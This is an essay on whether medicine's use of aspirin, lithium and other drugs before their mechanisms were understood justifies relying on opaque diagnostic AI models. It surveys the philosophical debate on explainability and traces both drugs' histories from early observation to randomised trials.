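# Drugs used before anyone knew how they worked, as a precedent for opaque diagnostic AI

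## The argument from unexplained drugs to unexplained diagnoses

Doctors have long used treatments that nobody could explain. They gave aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium to stabilize mood without a settled account of why it helps. A drug's mechanism of action is the chain of physical events by which it produces its effect. For many drugs in daily use, part or all of that chain is unknown.

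Philosophers and physicians now cite this record in a dispute about artificial intelligence. Software can diagnose a patient from a scan or a medical file, sometimes more accurately than a specialist, but no one can follow how it reaches the diagnosis. Some critics think doctors should therefore refuse to rely on it. Defenders answer with a precedent argument: medicine was right to use drugs before anyone knew how they worked, so opacity alone is no reason to refuse a diagnostic model.

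### Diagnostic models and their opacity

A diagnostic model is software trained on patient data to output a diagnosis or the probability of one. A common example is a model for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. Its developers start with a large collection of retinal photographs that specialists have labelled as diseased or healthy. They feed these to a deep neural network, which consists of many layers of simple computing units connected by adjustable numbers called weights. The weights are arbitrary at first, so the outputs are worthless. The training procedure compares each output with the specialist's label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this until the network correctly labels most of the photographs. Nobody writes into the program what a damaged retina looks like or why diabetes harms it.

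The developers then test the finished model on a second set of labelled photographs not used in training. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model clears. A patient with a positive result will care more about the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who have the disease. This depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and 50 of 1,000 people are ill. It flags 45 of the 50, along with 95 of the 950 healthy people, so only 45 of the 140 flagged people (32%) have the disease. In a clinic where 200 of every 1,000 patients are ill, the same model flags 180 ill and 80 healthy people, so 69% of those flagged have the disease.

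Nobody needs to know how the model reached its outputs to make these counts, and with a deep network nobody does. A model is opaque, or a black box, when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, even if they have access to its code and weights. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, point out that a complete description of such a model is always possible in principle, but would be too long and complex for a human to understand. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a test by which a program is opaque if, were it halted at any moment, no person or group could explain its current state, reconstruct the previous one or predict the next.

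Diagnostic AI models are opaque because of how developers make them. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) names three causes: the models can have billions of adjustable values, they lack explicitly written medical knowledge, and they are non-linear, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the values of others. The resulting model is also somewhat arbitrary, since training the same network from different starting weights can produce a different one.

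A model is explainable if its outputs come with reasons its users can understand. Developers often try to add these reasons afterwards. For images, they usually use a heat map, which colours the regions that most influenced the output, but the doctor still has to work out what about those regions mattered. "Reasoning" language models write out a series of steps leading to an answer, which looks more like a doctor's account. BMJ's *Are ‘AI doctors’ becoming more transparent than human ones?* (2025) calls this reasoning transparency and adds that the models remain mechanistically opaque. The steps are themselves an output, and the computation that produced them is no easier to follow.

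### What a randomised trial shows

In modern medicine, the standard evidence for a drug is the randomised trial, which assigns patients by chance to the drug or to a comparison group. If doctors chose who got a new drug, they might favour sicker or younger patients, and nobody could then separate the drug's effect from that of illness or age. Random assignment makes receiving the drug statistically independent of age, severity of disease and everything else that affects recovery, including factors nobody thought to record. The difference between the two groups' average outcomes is then an unbiased estimate of the drug's average effect, and researchers can work out how likely a difference of that size would be by chance.

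A trial measures a drug's effect without accounting for how the drug works, so a well-run trial gives evidence of the same quality whether or not the mechanism is understood. The result is an average over the participants, so it cannot settle whether a particular patient will benefit.

Evidence-based medicine, the movement that has shaped clinical teaching since the 1990s, based its ranking of evidence on this logic. In Grote's description, expert opinion is at the bottom, observational studies are higher, and randomised trials are at or near the top. Laboratory work on mechanisms counts for little because it gives only indirect evidence that a treatment helps patients.

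### London's case against demanding explanations

The philosopher Alex John London made the fullest early statement of the precedent argument in his 2019 *Hastings Center Report* essay "Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions". He was answering a demand dating to at least 1983, when the computer scientist William Swartout wrote that a program advising physicians must be able to justify its advice from sound medical principles, as a human consultant would.

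London traces the demand to Aristotle, for whom a *techne*, or productive science, joins practical skill to a theory of why the skill works. The empiric has only the skill, so he knows from experience that chicken is good for his patients but not why. The theorist knows that lean meat promotes health but may not know which meats are lean. A physician who has the *techne* prescribes chicken because it is lean. Aristotle ranked that physician highest, but he also held that the empiric often gets better results than the theorist, and that in some matters it is enough to establish the fact without the reason.

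Structural engineering is London's modern example of a *techne*. An engineer can calculate how a bridge will behave under a given load accurately enough for building, and can explain the reasons for each choice to a layperson, because her profession knows almost all the relevant causes. London's central claim is that medicine's knowledge of causes is patchy by comparison, and that doctors often find that a treatment works before they know why. His leading examples are aspirin and lithium.

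He supports this by pointing to how often theories fail. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved for any use, and half of those that reach phase III, the large trials that usually precede approval, fail there. Most of these drugs had a plausible account of how they ought to work. Plausible accounts have also done direct harm. Surgeons preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer for decades, on the theory that removing more tissue would make recurrence less likely, before a series of clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

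London then notes that patients in a clinic often differ from the people in the trials, so clinicians adjust for age, other illnesses and many other factors. It may be unclear what information they used, and equally qualified colleagues might judge the same case differently. In his view, clinicians are already using an opaque, associative model, and it is harder to audit than software because it is in their heads.

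A less sensitive test misses people who are ill, and a less specific one sends healthy people for procedures they do not need. London therefore argues that anyone who prefers a less accurate model because it is easier to follow owes patients an offsetting benefit. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" if there is no assurance of such a benefit.

London's charge applies only where explainability reduces accuracy. Blackman and Veerapen argue that it must, or at least that it can never improve it, because the explainable algorithms for a diagnostic task are a subset of all the algorithms that could perform it, and the best of a subset cannot outperform the best of the whole. This is true of the best possible algorithms, but a hospital can choose only among those that developers have found. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies that deep networks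 necessarily predict better than models people can understand. Medical data sets are often small, and a constraint that stops a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data may produce a better model in practice. However, *When is it safe to introduce an AI system into healthcare?* (Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu, 2026) warns that interpretable alternatives may be impossible for generative AI and large language models.

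Critics could cite a well-known case against him. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a neural network, which predicted death from pneumonia more accurately than the other models, rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other people. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care and the extra care kept them alive. A hospital that used the scores to decide whom to send home would have put these patients in danger. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight on asthma and correct it.

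London replies that the network correctly predicted who was likely to die under current practice, and that the mistake was expecting it to predict who would die without treatment. He recommends specifying the exact decision a model is meant to support and testing it on that decision. His account of the mistake is fair, but he concedes more than he acknowledges. The network would have passed a test on further records from the same hospitals, because asthmatic patients there did die less often. Catching the error required someone to notice that asthma oddly lowered the predicted risk, or a trial in which the scores guided care.

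London does ask for trials of that kind, and for more evidence than most advocates of explainability do. Instead of demanding explanations, he wants regulators to confine each model to specific tasks on which it has proved accurate, much as a drug's label lists the conditions it is for. He wants developers to test a model on several data sets that reflect the variety of real clinics, and to look for the conditions under which its accuracy breaks down. Before a model enters practice, prospective trials should compare it with the existing standard of care on outcomes that matter to patients. After that, hospitals should keep auditing it as clinical conditions change.

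### The argument in numbered form

Set out in steps, the precedent argument is this:

1. Medicine rightly used treatments whose mechanism nobody knew.
2. Evidence of benefit and harm made this right, and such evidence needs no mechanism.
3. Opaque diagnostic models can have evidence of the same kind and strength.

Therefore opacity alone is no reason to refuse them.

Premise 1 needs the word "rightly" because the fact that doctors did something does not justify it. Premise 2 provides the justification, which relies on the logic of the randomised trial. Premise 3 is a claim about what is possible, and only evidence about models can support it. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that a drug and a program should be treated alike if the evidence for them is alike. Grote therefore calls the reasoning a "consistency argument".

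The argument does not show that any particular model is good enough to use. A hospital may still refuse a model because it lacks good evidence, as an untested pill does, because it costs too much, or because it performs badly on the patients the hospital treats. The argument is also consistent with preferring the more explainable of two equally accurate models.

Some defenders go further than the precedent argument, which only removes one objection, and treat validation as sufficient for use. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, describes a "Validation View", on which a clinician may use a model's output once the model has met the safety and reliability standards that apply to drugs and devices.

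McCoy and colleagues (2022), in "Believing in Black Boxes", widened the range of precedents. They cite paracetamol, the diabetes drug metformin and many antidepressants, along with gastric bypass surgery for obesity, whose mechanism is also only partly understood. The surgery is a useful addition because it shows that the pattern extends beyond drugs. They also compare explainability with mechanistic reasoning, which evidence-based medicine usually ranks below statistical evidence. They value explainability as a means to better performance and greater trust, and see no reason to insist on it where it serves neither.

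### Reliabilism

London and McCoy's group argue from medical practice, while Durán and Jongsma reach a similar position from the theory of knowledge, using a form of reliabilism. In this debate, reliabilism means that doctors may rely on a model if tests have shown it to be accurate and useful, even if no one can explain it.

They begin with an objection to explanatory tools. Suppose a second program produces a heat map or decision tree that purports to show how an opaque model works. The doctor now needs a reason to believe that the picture is faithful to the model. If the second program is opaque too, the problem has only moved. They propose to leave the opacity where it is and look for grounds of trust outside the model, and they take four such grounds from earlier work on computer simulation:

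- verification and validation, which compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result is an artefact of the way the model was set up
- the record of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- the judgement of experts in the field.

If a program that calculates chemotherapy doses did well on these counts, a hospital using it would have good reason to believe its figures.

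The list of four indicators is sensible, but the theory behind it is thin. Under the formal definition, a reliable system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable process that has been lucky. Grote objects that this is a very low standard, since a model slightly better than a poor predecessor would meet it. He also objects that the indicators lack detailed standards for medical models. London's demand for trials that measure patient outcomes is stricter and easier to apply.

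Durán and Jongsma observe that physicians use MRI scanners without being able to explain fully how they work, and are still responsible for the mistakes that follow. The comparison is limited because physicists and engineers understand MRI scanners, while a deep network is opaque even to its developers. Drugs that were used before anyone knew how they worked are the closer precedent.

Durán and Jongsma argue that reliability can give a physician reason to believe a result without settling what to do about it. They imagine an algorithm that detects a raised risk of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both are putting safety first, and greater accuracy alone would not decide between them. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021),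 in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, found some of this compelling but still saw grounds for fear. Replying to commentators in *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma identified two widespread worries: whether their theory is a real alternative to transparency, and whether reliability is enough to deliver trust.

### A divided literature

Blackman and Veerapen give the most systematic picture of the dispute. On 1 May 2024 they searched six databases of medicine, technology and philosophy for peer-reviewed work in English that argued about whether clinical AI needs to be explainable. They kept 34 publications, which spanned six years and 25 journals. They scored each as for or against the requirement, kept a running tally by date, and found no consensus and no trend over time. Two authors recurred as figureheads, London for the reliabilists and the philosopher Luciano Floridi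 for those who want to add explicability to autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice as a fifth principle of medical ethics.

A tally like this measures how divided the authors are, and a short commentary counts as much as a sustained argument. The reviewers mostly sympathize with the reliabilists. They accept the case against black boxes that act autonomously, but complain that many advocates of explainability treat every opaque model as if it made decisions without a doctor.

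Some researchers have recently asked when opaque models are acceptable, including Prince and Savulescu (2026) in *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?* Allen and colleagues offer hospitals a decision procedure that calls for more oversight as the risk rises and takes account of cost-effectiveness and informed consent.

Critics dispute several parts of the precedent argument. The philosophers whose work Wilde surveys in *The EBM+ Movement* dispute premise 2, because they hold that studies of mechanism help to establish whether a treatment works. Berman Chan rejects the assumption that drugs and diagnoses backed by similar evidence should be treated alike, because a doctor who prescribes lithium knows what considerations went into that decision, while a doctor who relays an opaque diagnosis doesn't know what went into the diagnosis. Holm disputes the same assumption for decisions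 that doctors share with patients, which he thinks require an explanation as well as validation.

Premise 3 has drawn the most criticism. Grote argues that a drug's measured effect carries over to new hospitals more reliably than a model's measured accuracy does. Stier's objection is about silent updates, which change a model already in use without its users being told. After such an update, the evidence may no longer describe the model they are using. Joshua Hatherley, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard deny that accuracy is the right comparison for a drug's benefit, because an accurate diagnosis helps a patient only through what doctors and patients do with it.

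## Aspirin and lithium: treatments adopted on observed effect

London's two leading examples, aspirin and lithium, seem to support premise 1, that medicine rightly used treatments whose mechanism nobody knew. Both drugs help patients, but for decades doctors had little sound evidence that they did. Using a drug without such evidence is harder to defend than using one without knowing how it works.

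### Stone's willow bark

In 1763 Edward Stone, an Oxfordshire clergyman, wrote to the president of the Royal Society about a cure for agues, recurring fevers often caused by malaria. He had noticed that white willow bark was as bitter as Peruvian bark, the South American source of quinine and the established remedy. He also believed the common maxim that cures grow near the causes of disease, and willows grow in damp ground, where agues were common.

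*From plant extract to molecular panacea* (Wood, 2015) reports that Stone then left a pound of bark beside a baker's oven for three months, ground it to powder and took it for his own fever, starting with a small dose. Over the next five years he gave it to about 50 people, and nearly all of them recovered. A few, whose fever returned every fourth day, improved only partly. When Stone added one part Peruvian bark to four or five parts willow, their fevers also went away.

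Stone's results are weaker evidence that willow bark lowers fever than Wood suggests in calling them the first convincing demonstration, because Stone had no comparison group and agues come and go without treatment. The patients who needed Peruvian bark probably had malaria, which responds to the quinine in that bark but not to willow. Wood puts Stone's dose at about 3.6 grams of powder, of which perhaps 2% was salicylates, the active compounds. That is roughly 72 milligrams, less than a quarter of the drug in a five-grain aspirin tablet, so some of the recoveries may have owed little to the bark. Stone still found a useful drug, although his reasons for trying it were also unsound, since bitterness is no guide to what a plant does and cures do not grow near the causes of disease.

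### Aspirin as a painkiller

Nineteenth-century doctors gave sodium salicylate for arthritis, but it irritated the stomach. In August 1897 Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at the German company Bayer, made a pure and stable relative of it, acetylsalicylic acid. His senior colleague Arthur Eichengrün later claimed to have directed the work. Bayer's head of pharmacology, Heinrich Dreser, tested the compound on animals, and the company began selling it as Aspirin in 1899. By 1904 annual production was over 25 tonnes, according to *Acetylsalicylic Acid*, a review of the drug's history.

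The Aspirin Foundation's *The Aspirin Story* mentions successful human trials before aspirin's launch. These cannot have been trials in the modern sense, because the first published randomised trial, of streptomycin for tuberculosis, came out in 1948, according to *The Rise of a Legend*, a history of lithium (Fountoulakis, 2025). For its first half-century, then, the case for aspirin as a painkiller rested on the experience of doctors and patients.

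People's everyday experience with aspirin was some evidence that it worked. A person who takes a tablet for a headache usually knows within an hour or two whether the pain has eased, and millions of people repeated the observation. But headaches also pass without treatment, and people who expect relief often report it. Everyday experience is even less reliable for detecting harms that are rare, delayed or easy to blame on the illness.

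Bayer had wanted a salicylate that was gentler on the stomach, but aspirin can make the stomach bleed. A more serious danger to children took about eighty years to find. In 1963 Douglas Reye, a pathologist in Sydney, described children who seemed to be getting over a viral infection when their brains swelled and fat built up in their livers. Many of them died. Around 1980, investigators in several American states found that children with this condition, called Reye's syndrome, were much more likely to have taken aspirin than children who had had similar infections without developing it. The US government required warning labels from 1986, and parents turned to other medicines. Reported American cases fell from 555 in 1980 to no more than 36 a year from 1987.

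Nobody has fully explained how aspirin contributes to Reye's syndrome. Investigators found the link by comparing groups of children, which supports premise 2, the claim that evidence of benefit and harm doesn't require a known mechanism. By then, biochemists had known aspirin's main mechanism for nine years, but no one had predicted the link from it.

### Vane's experiments on prostaglandins

In 1971, John Vane and his colleagues at the Royal College of Surgeons in London discovered how aspirin works. The mechanism involves prostaglandins, short-lived chemical messengers that cells make from a fatty acid called arachidonic acid. Some prostaglandins cause fever and swelling and make nerves more sensitive to pain.

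In 1969 Vane and Priscilla Piper had found that guinea-pig lungs in allergic shock release a substance that makes strips of rabbit artery contract, and that aspirin stops the release. This led Vane to suspect that aspirin was preventing cells from making prostaglandins and related compounds.

To test this, he ground up guinea-pig lungs and spun the mixture in a centrifuge to remove intact cells and debris, leaving a fluid that contained the enzymes that make prostaglandins. He added arachidonic acid and measured the prostaglandin produced by applying the fluid to strips of rat stomach and colon, which contract more strongly the more prostaglandin they receive. Then he repeated the procedure with a drug in the fluid. Aspirin reduced the amount of prostaglandin, and more aspirin reduced it further. Indomethacin, a stronger anti-inflammatory drug, inhibited production more strongly than aspirin,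 and sodium salicylate inhibited it less. Morphine, which relieves pain by acting on nerve cells, had little effect.

The drugs had to be interfering with the production of prostaglandin. The fluid contained no intact cells, so they could not have been acting on nerves or stopping cells from releasing prostaglandin already made. The drugs that were stronger in the test tube were also stronger against inflammation, which made it likely that they worked the same way in patients. Vane shared the 1982 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for research on prostaglandins.

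Biochemists later found that the enzyme aspirin blocks, cyclo-oxygenase, comes in two main forms. Many tissues, including the stomach lining, make COX-1 all the time, while COX-2 appears mainly where there is injury or inflammation. Aspirin permanently disables COX-1 by attaching a small chemical group, called an acetyl group, to it. *Variability in the Responsiveness to Low-Dose Aspirin* recounts how Philip Majerus and his collaborators studied this step in the mid-1970s, using aspirin with a radioactive acetyl group on proteins from human platelets.

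Platelets are the cell fragments that clump together to start a blood clot. They use the enzyme COX-1 to make thromboxane A2, which promotes clumping. Aspirin disables COX-1, and platelets, unlike most cells, cannot replace it, so a single exposure affects a platelet for the rest of its life. A small daily dose can therefore reduce clotting all day, even though the body clears aspirin within hours.

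The discovery also suggested how to make a better painkiller. If blocking COX-1 harmed the stomach and blocking COX-2 relieved inflammation, a drug that blocked only COX-2 should relieve inflammation without causing bleeding. COX-2 has a cleft that COX-1 lacks, and chemists designed molecules to fit it. The new drugs were easier on the stomach, but patients taking them had more heart attacks and strokes, and Wood reports that manufacturers withdrew most of the drugs. This probably happened because the cells lining blood vessels use COX-2 to make prostacyclin, which inhibits clotting. The drugs reduced prostacyclin but not the thromboxane made by platelets, which promotes clotting. The designers had the biochemistry right, but they could not predict from it whether patients would be better off overall.

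### Aspirin for the heart

A Californian general practitioner, Laurence Craven, was giving aspirin to prevent heart attacks more than twenty years before Vane's experiments. Accounts of what prompted him differ. In *The Aspirin Foundation Scientific Conference*, Peter Elwood, who later ran the first randomised trial of the idea, mentions bleeding after dental work. According to *Aspirin 4000 years and still learning*, Craven noticed that many of his tonsillectomy patients bled badly enough to need hospital care after he started recommending aspirin chewing gum. In both accounts, he saw that aspirin made people bleed. He combined this with the then-disputed theory that blood clots cause heart attacks, and advised men to take aspirin every day.

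*Dental Extraction Can Be Performed Safely in Patients on Aspirin Therapy* records Craven's report that none of his first 400 patients had a heart attack between 1948 and 1950. By 1956 he had recommended aspirin to about 8,000 people. He had no comparison group, so nobody could tell how many heart attacks to expect without the drug. He also thought women had fewer heart attacks because they were more willing to take aspirin, which men regarded as unmasculine.

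Craven predicted that aspirin users would have fewer heart attacks before he had observed it, and then went looking for the effect. He based the prediction on a side effect of the drug, bleeding, and on a theory of the disease. He did not derive it from aspirin's mechanism, because he had no idea why the drug caused bleeding and, in Elwood's account, knew nothing of the research on platelets.

In 1968, before the trials began to report, John O'Brien, a haematologist in Portsmouth, showed in the laboratory that very low doses of aspirin made platelets less sticky. The tests of the day suggested a small effect, and researchers described aspirin as a weak antiplatelet drug that caused only a minor clotting defect. Someone relying on those measurements might reasonably have doubted that it would save lives.

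In 1974 Elwood and his colleagues published their trial of aspirin in men who had already had a heart attack. The James Lind Library's *The first randomized trial of aspirin for heart attack* reports that 47 men died on aspirin and 61 on placebo. This was encouraging but inconclusive, because the groups were nearly equal in size and a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about one trial in five even if aspirin did nothing. In 1978 a Canadian group reported that aspirin lowered the risk of stroke. The American Society of Hematology's *Milestones in Antiplatelet Drugs* (2008) lists theirs as the first randomised trial to show a benefit.

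The decisive trial for heart attacks was ISIS-2, published in *The Lancet* in 1988. Its investigators enrolled 17,187 people in 417 hospitals within a day of the start of a suspected heart attack. They randomly assigned each patient to aspirin, the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase, both, or neither, which let them measure each drug's effect separately in the same patients. Over five weeks, 9.4% of those assigned a month of daily aspirin died of heart attacks or other vascular causes, compared with 11.8% of those given placebo tablets. That is about 24 fewer deaths for every 1,000 people treated. Aspirin reduced these deaths by about a fifth, close to the reduction in Elwood's trial, but ISIS-2 had enough patients to rule out chance.

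ISIS-2 did not settle whether healthy people should take aspirin. In ASPREE, which reported in 2018, investigators in Australia and the United States gave 19,114 healthy older people, most aged 70 or over, either 100 milligrams of aspirin a day or a placebo, and followed them for a median of 4.7 years. About as many people died, developed dementia or became persistently disabled on aspirin (21.5 per 1,000 a year) as on placebo (21.2). Major bleeding was more common on aspirin, at 8.6 per 1,000 a year compared with 6.2 on placebo.

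Aspirin acts on platelets in the same way in a healthy 75-year-old as in someone having a heart attack. But the healthy person is less likely to form a dangerous clot soon, so aspirin offers them less benefit to weigh against the risk of bleeding. Doctors knew the mechanism in great detail by 2018 and still needed a trial of 19,000 people to learn whether the benefit outweighed the risk.

### Lithium and the uric acid theory

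Doctors first used lithium because of a theory that turned out to be false. In the nineteenth century many doctors blamed excess uric acid for gout, headaches, diabetes and mental illness, and chemists had found that lithium salts dissolve uric acid in the laboratory. In 1871 the New York neurologist William Hammond reported that lithium bromide calmed patients with acute mania. In Denmark the brothers Carl and Frederik Lange gave lithium for depression and reported good results. Frederik had treated 35 patients by 1894.

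These reports are hard to interpret because none of the doctors used a control group, and bromide, a sedative, may have been what calmed Hammond's patients. By about 1900, psychiatrists had given up the uric acid theory of mood disorders, and lithium with it. If the Langes' results were real, patients lost a useful drug for half a century because doctors judged it by the theory behind it. This episode supports the precedent argument better than lithium's later history does, although the evidence the doctors set aside was weak.

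### Cade's guinea pigs and his patients

John Cade, an Australian psychiatrist, brought lithium back into medicine after the Second World War while working at a hospital near Melbourne. He supposed that mania came from too much of some normal substance in the body, much as an overactive thyroid produces too much hormone, and that the excess would pass into the urine. To look for it, he injected patients' urine into the abdomens of guinea pigs. Urine from some manic patients killed the animals at 0.25 millilitres per 30 grams of body weight, while the lethal dose of urine from everyone else, including healthy people, was at least 0.75 millilitres.

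Urea, an ordinary waste product, killed guinea pigs in the same way, but the manic patients' urine contained no more of it than other people's, so Cade tested whether uric acid made urea more poisonous. Uric acid barely dissolves in water, so he used its most soluble salt, lithium urate. To his surprise, the animals survived better. Lithium carbonate, which contains no uric acid, protected them too, so the lithium seemed to be responsible. Cade also noticed that animals given lithium became lethargic for an hour or two, and decided to try it on agitated patients.

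Cade admitted in print that it seemed "a long distance from lethargy in guinea pigs" to psychotic excitement (Schioldann, *History of the Introduction of Lithium into Medicine and Psychiatry*). The Danish physician Mogens Schou, who later did more than anyone to establish lithium as a treatment, could produce the lethargy only with strongly toxic doses and concluded that Cade had been poisoning his animals. *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?* (Belmaker, 2025) calls the discovery "a comedy of errors".

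Cade took lithium himself for two weeks, then gave it to ten patients with mania, six with schizophrenia and three with severe depression. He published the results in September 1949. Malhi and Bell (2024), in *British contributions to the therapeutic use of John Cade's lithium*, report that eight of the ten manic patients benefited considerably, while Fountoulakis describes dramatic improvement in all ten. Some of the patients with schizophrenia became calmer, but their illness did not fundamentally change. Those with depression neither improved nor got worse.

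Cade used no placebo or control group. His evidence was still better than Stone's in one respect, because some of his patients had been ill for years without a break and were unlikely to recover suddenly by chance. His first patient, known as WB, had been manic for five years. On lithium he became well enough to leave hospital. He stopped taking it, relapsed and was readmitted, then recovered within two weeks of starting again. This is reasonable evidence that lithium was working in this man, but much weaker evidence of how often it would work in others, or at what risk.

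For months, WB's stomach had been upset whenever he took lithium. Cade stopped the drug, then restarted it when the mania returned. WB became semi-comatose, had three seizures, and died on 23 May 1950, eight months after the paper appeared. Cade recorded the cause of death as lithium poisoning but never properly reported it to his profession. He stopped using lithium and discouraged others from using it.

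### Lithium poisoning and blood levels

At the same time, other people were dying from lithium they had taken for non-psychiatric reasons. American companies sold lithium chloride, which tastes salty, as a table salt substitute for people with heart disease or high blood pressure. These people were at particular risk because the kidneys retain lithium when the body is short of sodium. *Lithium orotate* recounts that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned the substitutes after several deaths in 1949. *Lithium in mania and depression*, a later article in *Drug and Therapeutics Bulletin*, describes the "sinister reputation" that lithium acquired in the United States.

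The margin between a useful dose of lithium and a dangerous one is narrow, and it varies from person to person and with salt intake. To stay within it, the physiologist Edward Trautner and the psychiatrist Charles Noack, working in Melbourne, measured the lithium in their patients' blood with a flame photometer. This device heats a sample until the metals in it glow, and the brightness at a given colour shows how much of each metal is present. They lowered or stopped the dose when signs of poisoning appeared. In 1951 they reported on about 100 patients. None died or suffered serious poisoning, and all but one of the more than 30 with mania improved.

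The average blood level in their patients was about 1.0 milliequivalent per litre (1 millimole per litre). Blood levels were an imperfect guide to poisoning. One patient reached 2.1 without any sign of it, and Schou later found only a loose relation between blood level and symptoms. Researchers did not establish the recommended range with certainty until 1976. Even so, measuring blood levels made lithium safe enough to study, though nobody knew what it did in the brain.

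### Schou's trials and his critics

Schou ran the first controlled trial of lithium for mania, which he and his colleagues published in 1954 as *The Treatment of Manic Psychoses by the Administration of Lithium Salts*. He assigned patients to lithium or placebo by coin toss, and some alternated between the two every two weeks. Only part of the group was properly randomised. Fountoulakis regards the trial as one of the first randomised trials in psychiatry, and perhaps the very first. Malhi and Bell consider the first properly conducted placebo-controlled trial of lithium to be one that the British doctor Ronald Maggs published in 1963.

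The evidence for lithium grew slowly. When Schou reviewed the literature in 1959, he found 15 reports covering 370 manic patients worldwide. Their doctors said that 304 of them (82%) had improved, but only Schou's own study had a control group, and the reports defined mania and improvement differently. France approved lithium two years later.

Many psychiatrists doubted that lithium worked. *A History of the Pharmacological Treatment of Bipolar Disorder* reports that in 1960 a standard pharmacology textbook declared that lithium had "no therapeutic applications". According to the American psychiatrist Nathan Kline, whom the paper cites, psychiatrists distrusted such a simple remedy for such a complex disease and could not see how one drug could work against both mania and depression, while drug companies had no interest in something they could not patent. Lithium met resistance partly because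 doctors could not explain it, so doctors have been less willing to accept unexplained treatments than the precedent argument suggests.

The fiercest dispute was over whether lithium prevented relapses. In 1967 Poul Christian Baastrup and Schou compared patients' histories before and after they began taking lithium regularly. Before treatment the patients relapsed every eight months on average, and afterwards every 60 to 85 months. Their time in mania fell from 13 weeks a year to less than two.

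Barry Blackwell and Michael Shepherd, psychiatrists at the Maudsley Hospital in London, argued in "Prophylactic Lithium: Another Therapeutic Myth?" (*The Lancet*, 1968) that Schou's methods lacked adequate controls. Before-and-after comparisons are weak evidence for an illness that comes in episodes, because patients tend to start a preventive drug after an unusually bad spell, and a quieter spell often follows regardless of treatment. The doctors judging relapses also knew who was on lithium. Some of the criticism was personal. Schou had treated his own brother with lithium, and rumours spread that he took it himself, which he denied. But Fountoulakis concludes that the Maudsley critics were probably right about the methods.

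Baastrup, Schou and their colleagues answered with a discontinuation trial. They randomly assigned 84 patients who had been stable on lithium for at least a year to stay on it or switch to a placebo. Neither the patients nor the doctors assessing them knew who was taking which. Within five months, 21 of the 39 patients on placebo had relapsed, compared with none of the 45 on lithium. *The Lancet* at first rejected the paper because its editor thought lithium had received enough publicity, but published it in August 1970.

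A difference of 21 to zero is far too large to attribute to chance. But stopping lithium abruptly may itself provoke an episode, so the trial may exaggerate how much the drug prevents. In 1971, Alec Coppen, Maggs and their colleagues reported a controlled trial in Britain that also found a preventive effect.

The FDA approved lithium for manic episodes in April 1970, four months before the discontinuation trial appeared. The United States was the fiftieth country to approve it. The FDA did not approve lithium for preventing episodes until 1974.

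Later evidence on lithium is more mixed. In the BALANCE trial, published in 2010, 59% of patients on lithium alone relapsed, against 69% on valproate, an epilepsy drug that also stabilizes mood. Malhi and Bell consider this a victory for lithium, whereas Belmaker calls the difference small and thinks patients should give more weight to side effects. Those side effects took many years of use to measure. In 2012, about sixty years after Cade's work on lithium, Rebecca McKnight and her colleagues reviewed nearly 400 studies and judged most of them methodologically weak. They found a low risk of kidney failure but significant risks to the thyroid and parathyroid glands.

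### The search for lithium's mechanism

For a long time the leading explanation of lithium's effect was inositol depletion, which the biochemist Michael Berridge and his colleagues proposed in the 1980s. When a chemical signal reaches certain receptors on a nerve cell, an enzyme splits a fatty molecule in the cell's membrane. One fragment, inositol triphosphate, makes stores inside the cell release calcium, which changes how the cell behaves. The cell then breaks this fragment down to inositol, which it uses to rebuild the membrane molecule. Lithium blocks inositol monophosphatase, the enzyme that completes this breakdown, so the cell runs short of inositol and its signals weaken.

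The theory offered an attractive explanation for why lithium calms an overactive brain without dulling a normal one. Lithium binds to the enzyme while the enzyme is processing its target, so it should have the most effect in the busiest cells. The concentrations also fit the theory, since Belmaker reports that lithium inhibits the enzyme at 0.8 millimoles per litre, close to the 1.0 that Trautner and Noack measured in patients' blood. *Inositol Phosphates and Synthesizing Enzymes* notes that valproate and carbamazepine, two other mood stabilizers, also lower inositol.

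If lithium helps patients by depleting inositol, another drug that depletes it should have similar effects. Belmaker's laboratory tested ebselen, which inhibits the same enzyme as lithium and lowers inositol in the brain, and reported in 2020 that it failed to reproduce lithium's effects in key behavioural tests on animals. Giving extra inositol also failed to reverse lithium poisoning, although the theory predicts that it should. These results weaken the theory but do not refute it, since ebselen has other actions and animal behaviour is a poor model of bipolar disorder.

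The main competing explanation is that lithium inhibits glycogen synthase kinase-3 (GSK-3), an enzyme that regulates many others by attaching phosphate groups to them. GSK-3 affects how nerve cells fire, form connections and survive. Lithium can inhibit it directly, by occupying a site that normally holds magnesium, and indirectly, by increasing a chemical change that switches it off. *Reconceptualizing bipolar disorder through an integrative biological lens*, a recent review, calls GSK-3 inhibition one of lithium's key mechanisms.

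Belmaker is sceptical here too, because direct inhibition of GSK-3 needs about 2.1 millimoles of lithium per litre, around twice the usual level in treated patients, and so may have more to do with lithium's toxicity than with its benefits. A selective inhibitor that reached the brain could settle the question, but after more than twenty years nobody has developed one fit to test in patients as an alternative to lithium.

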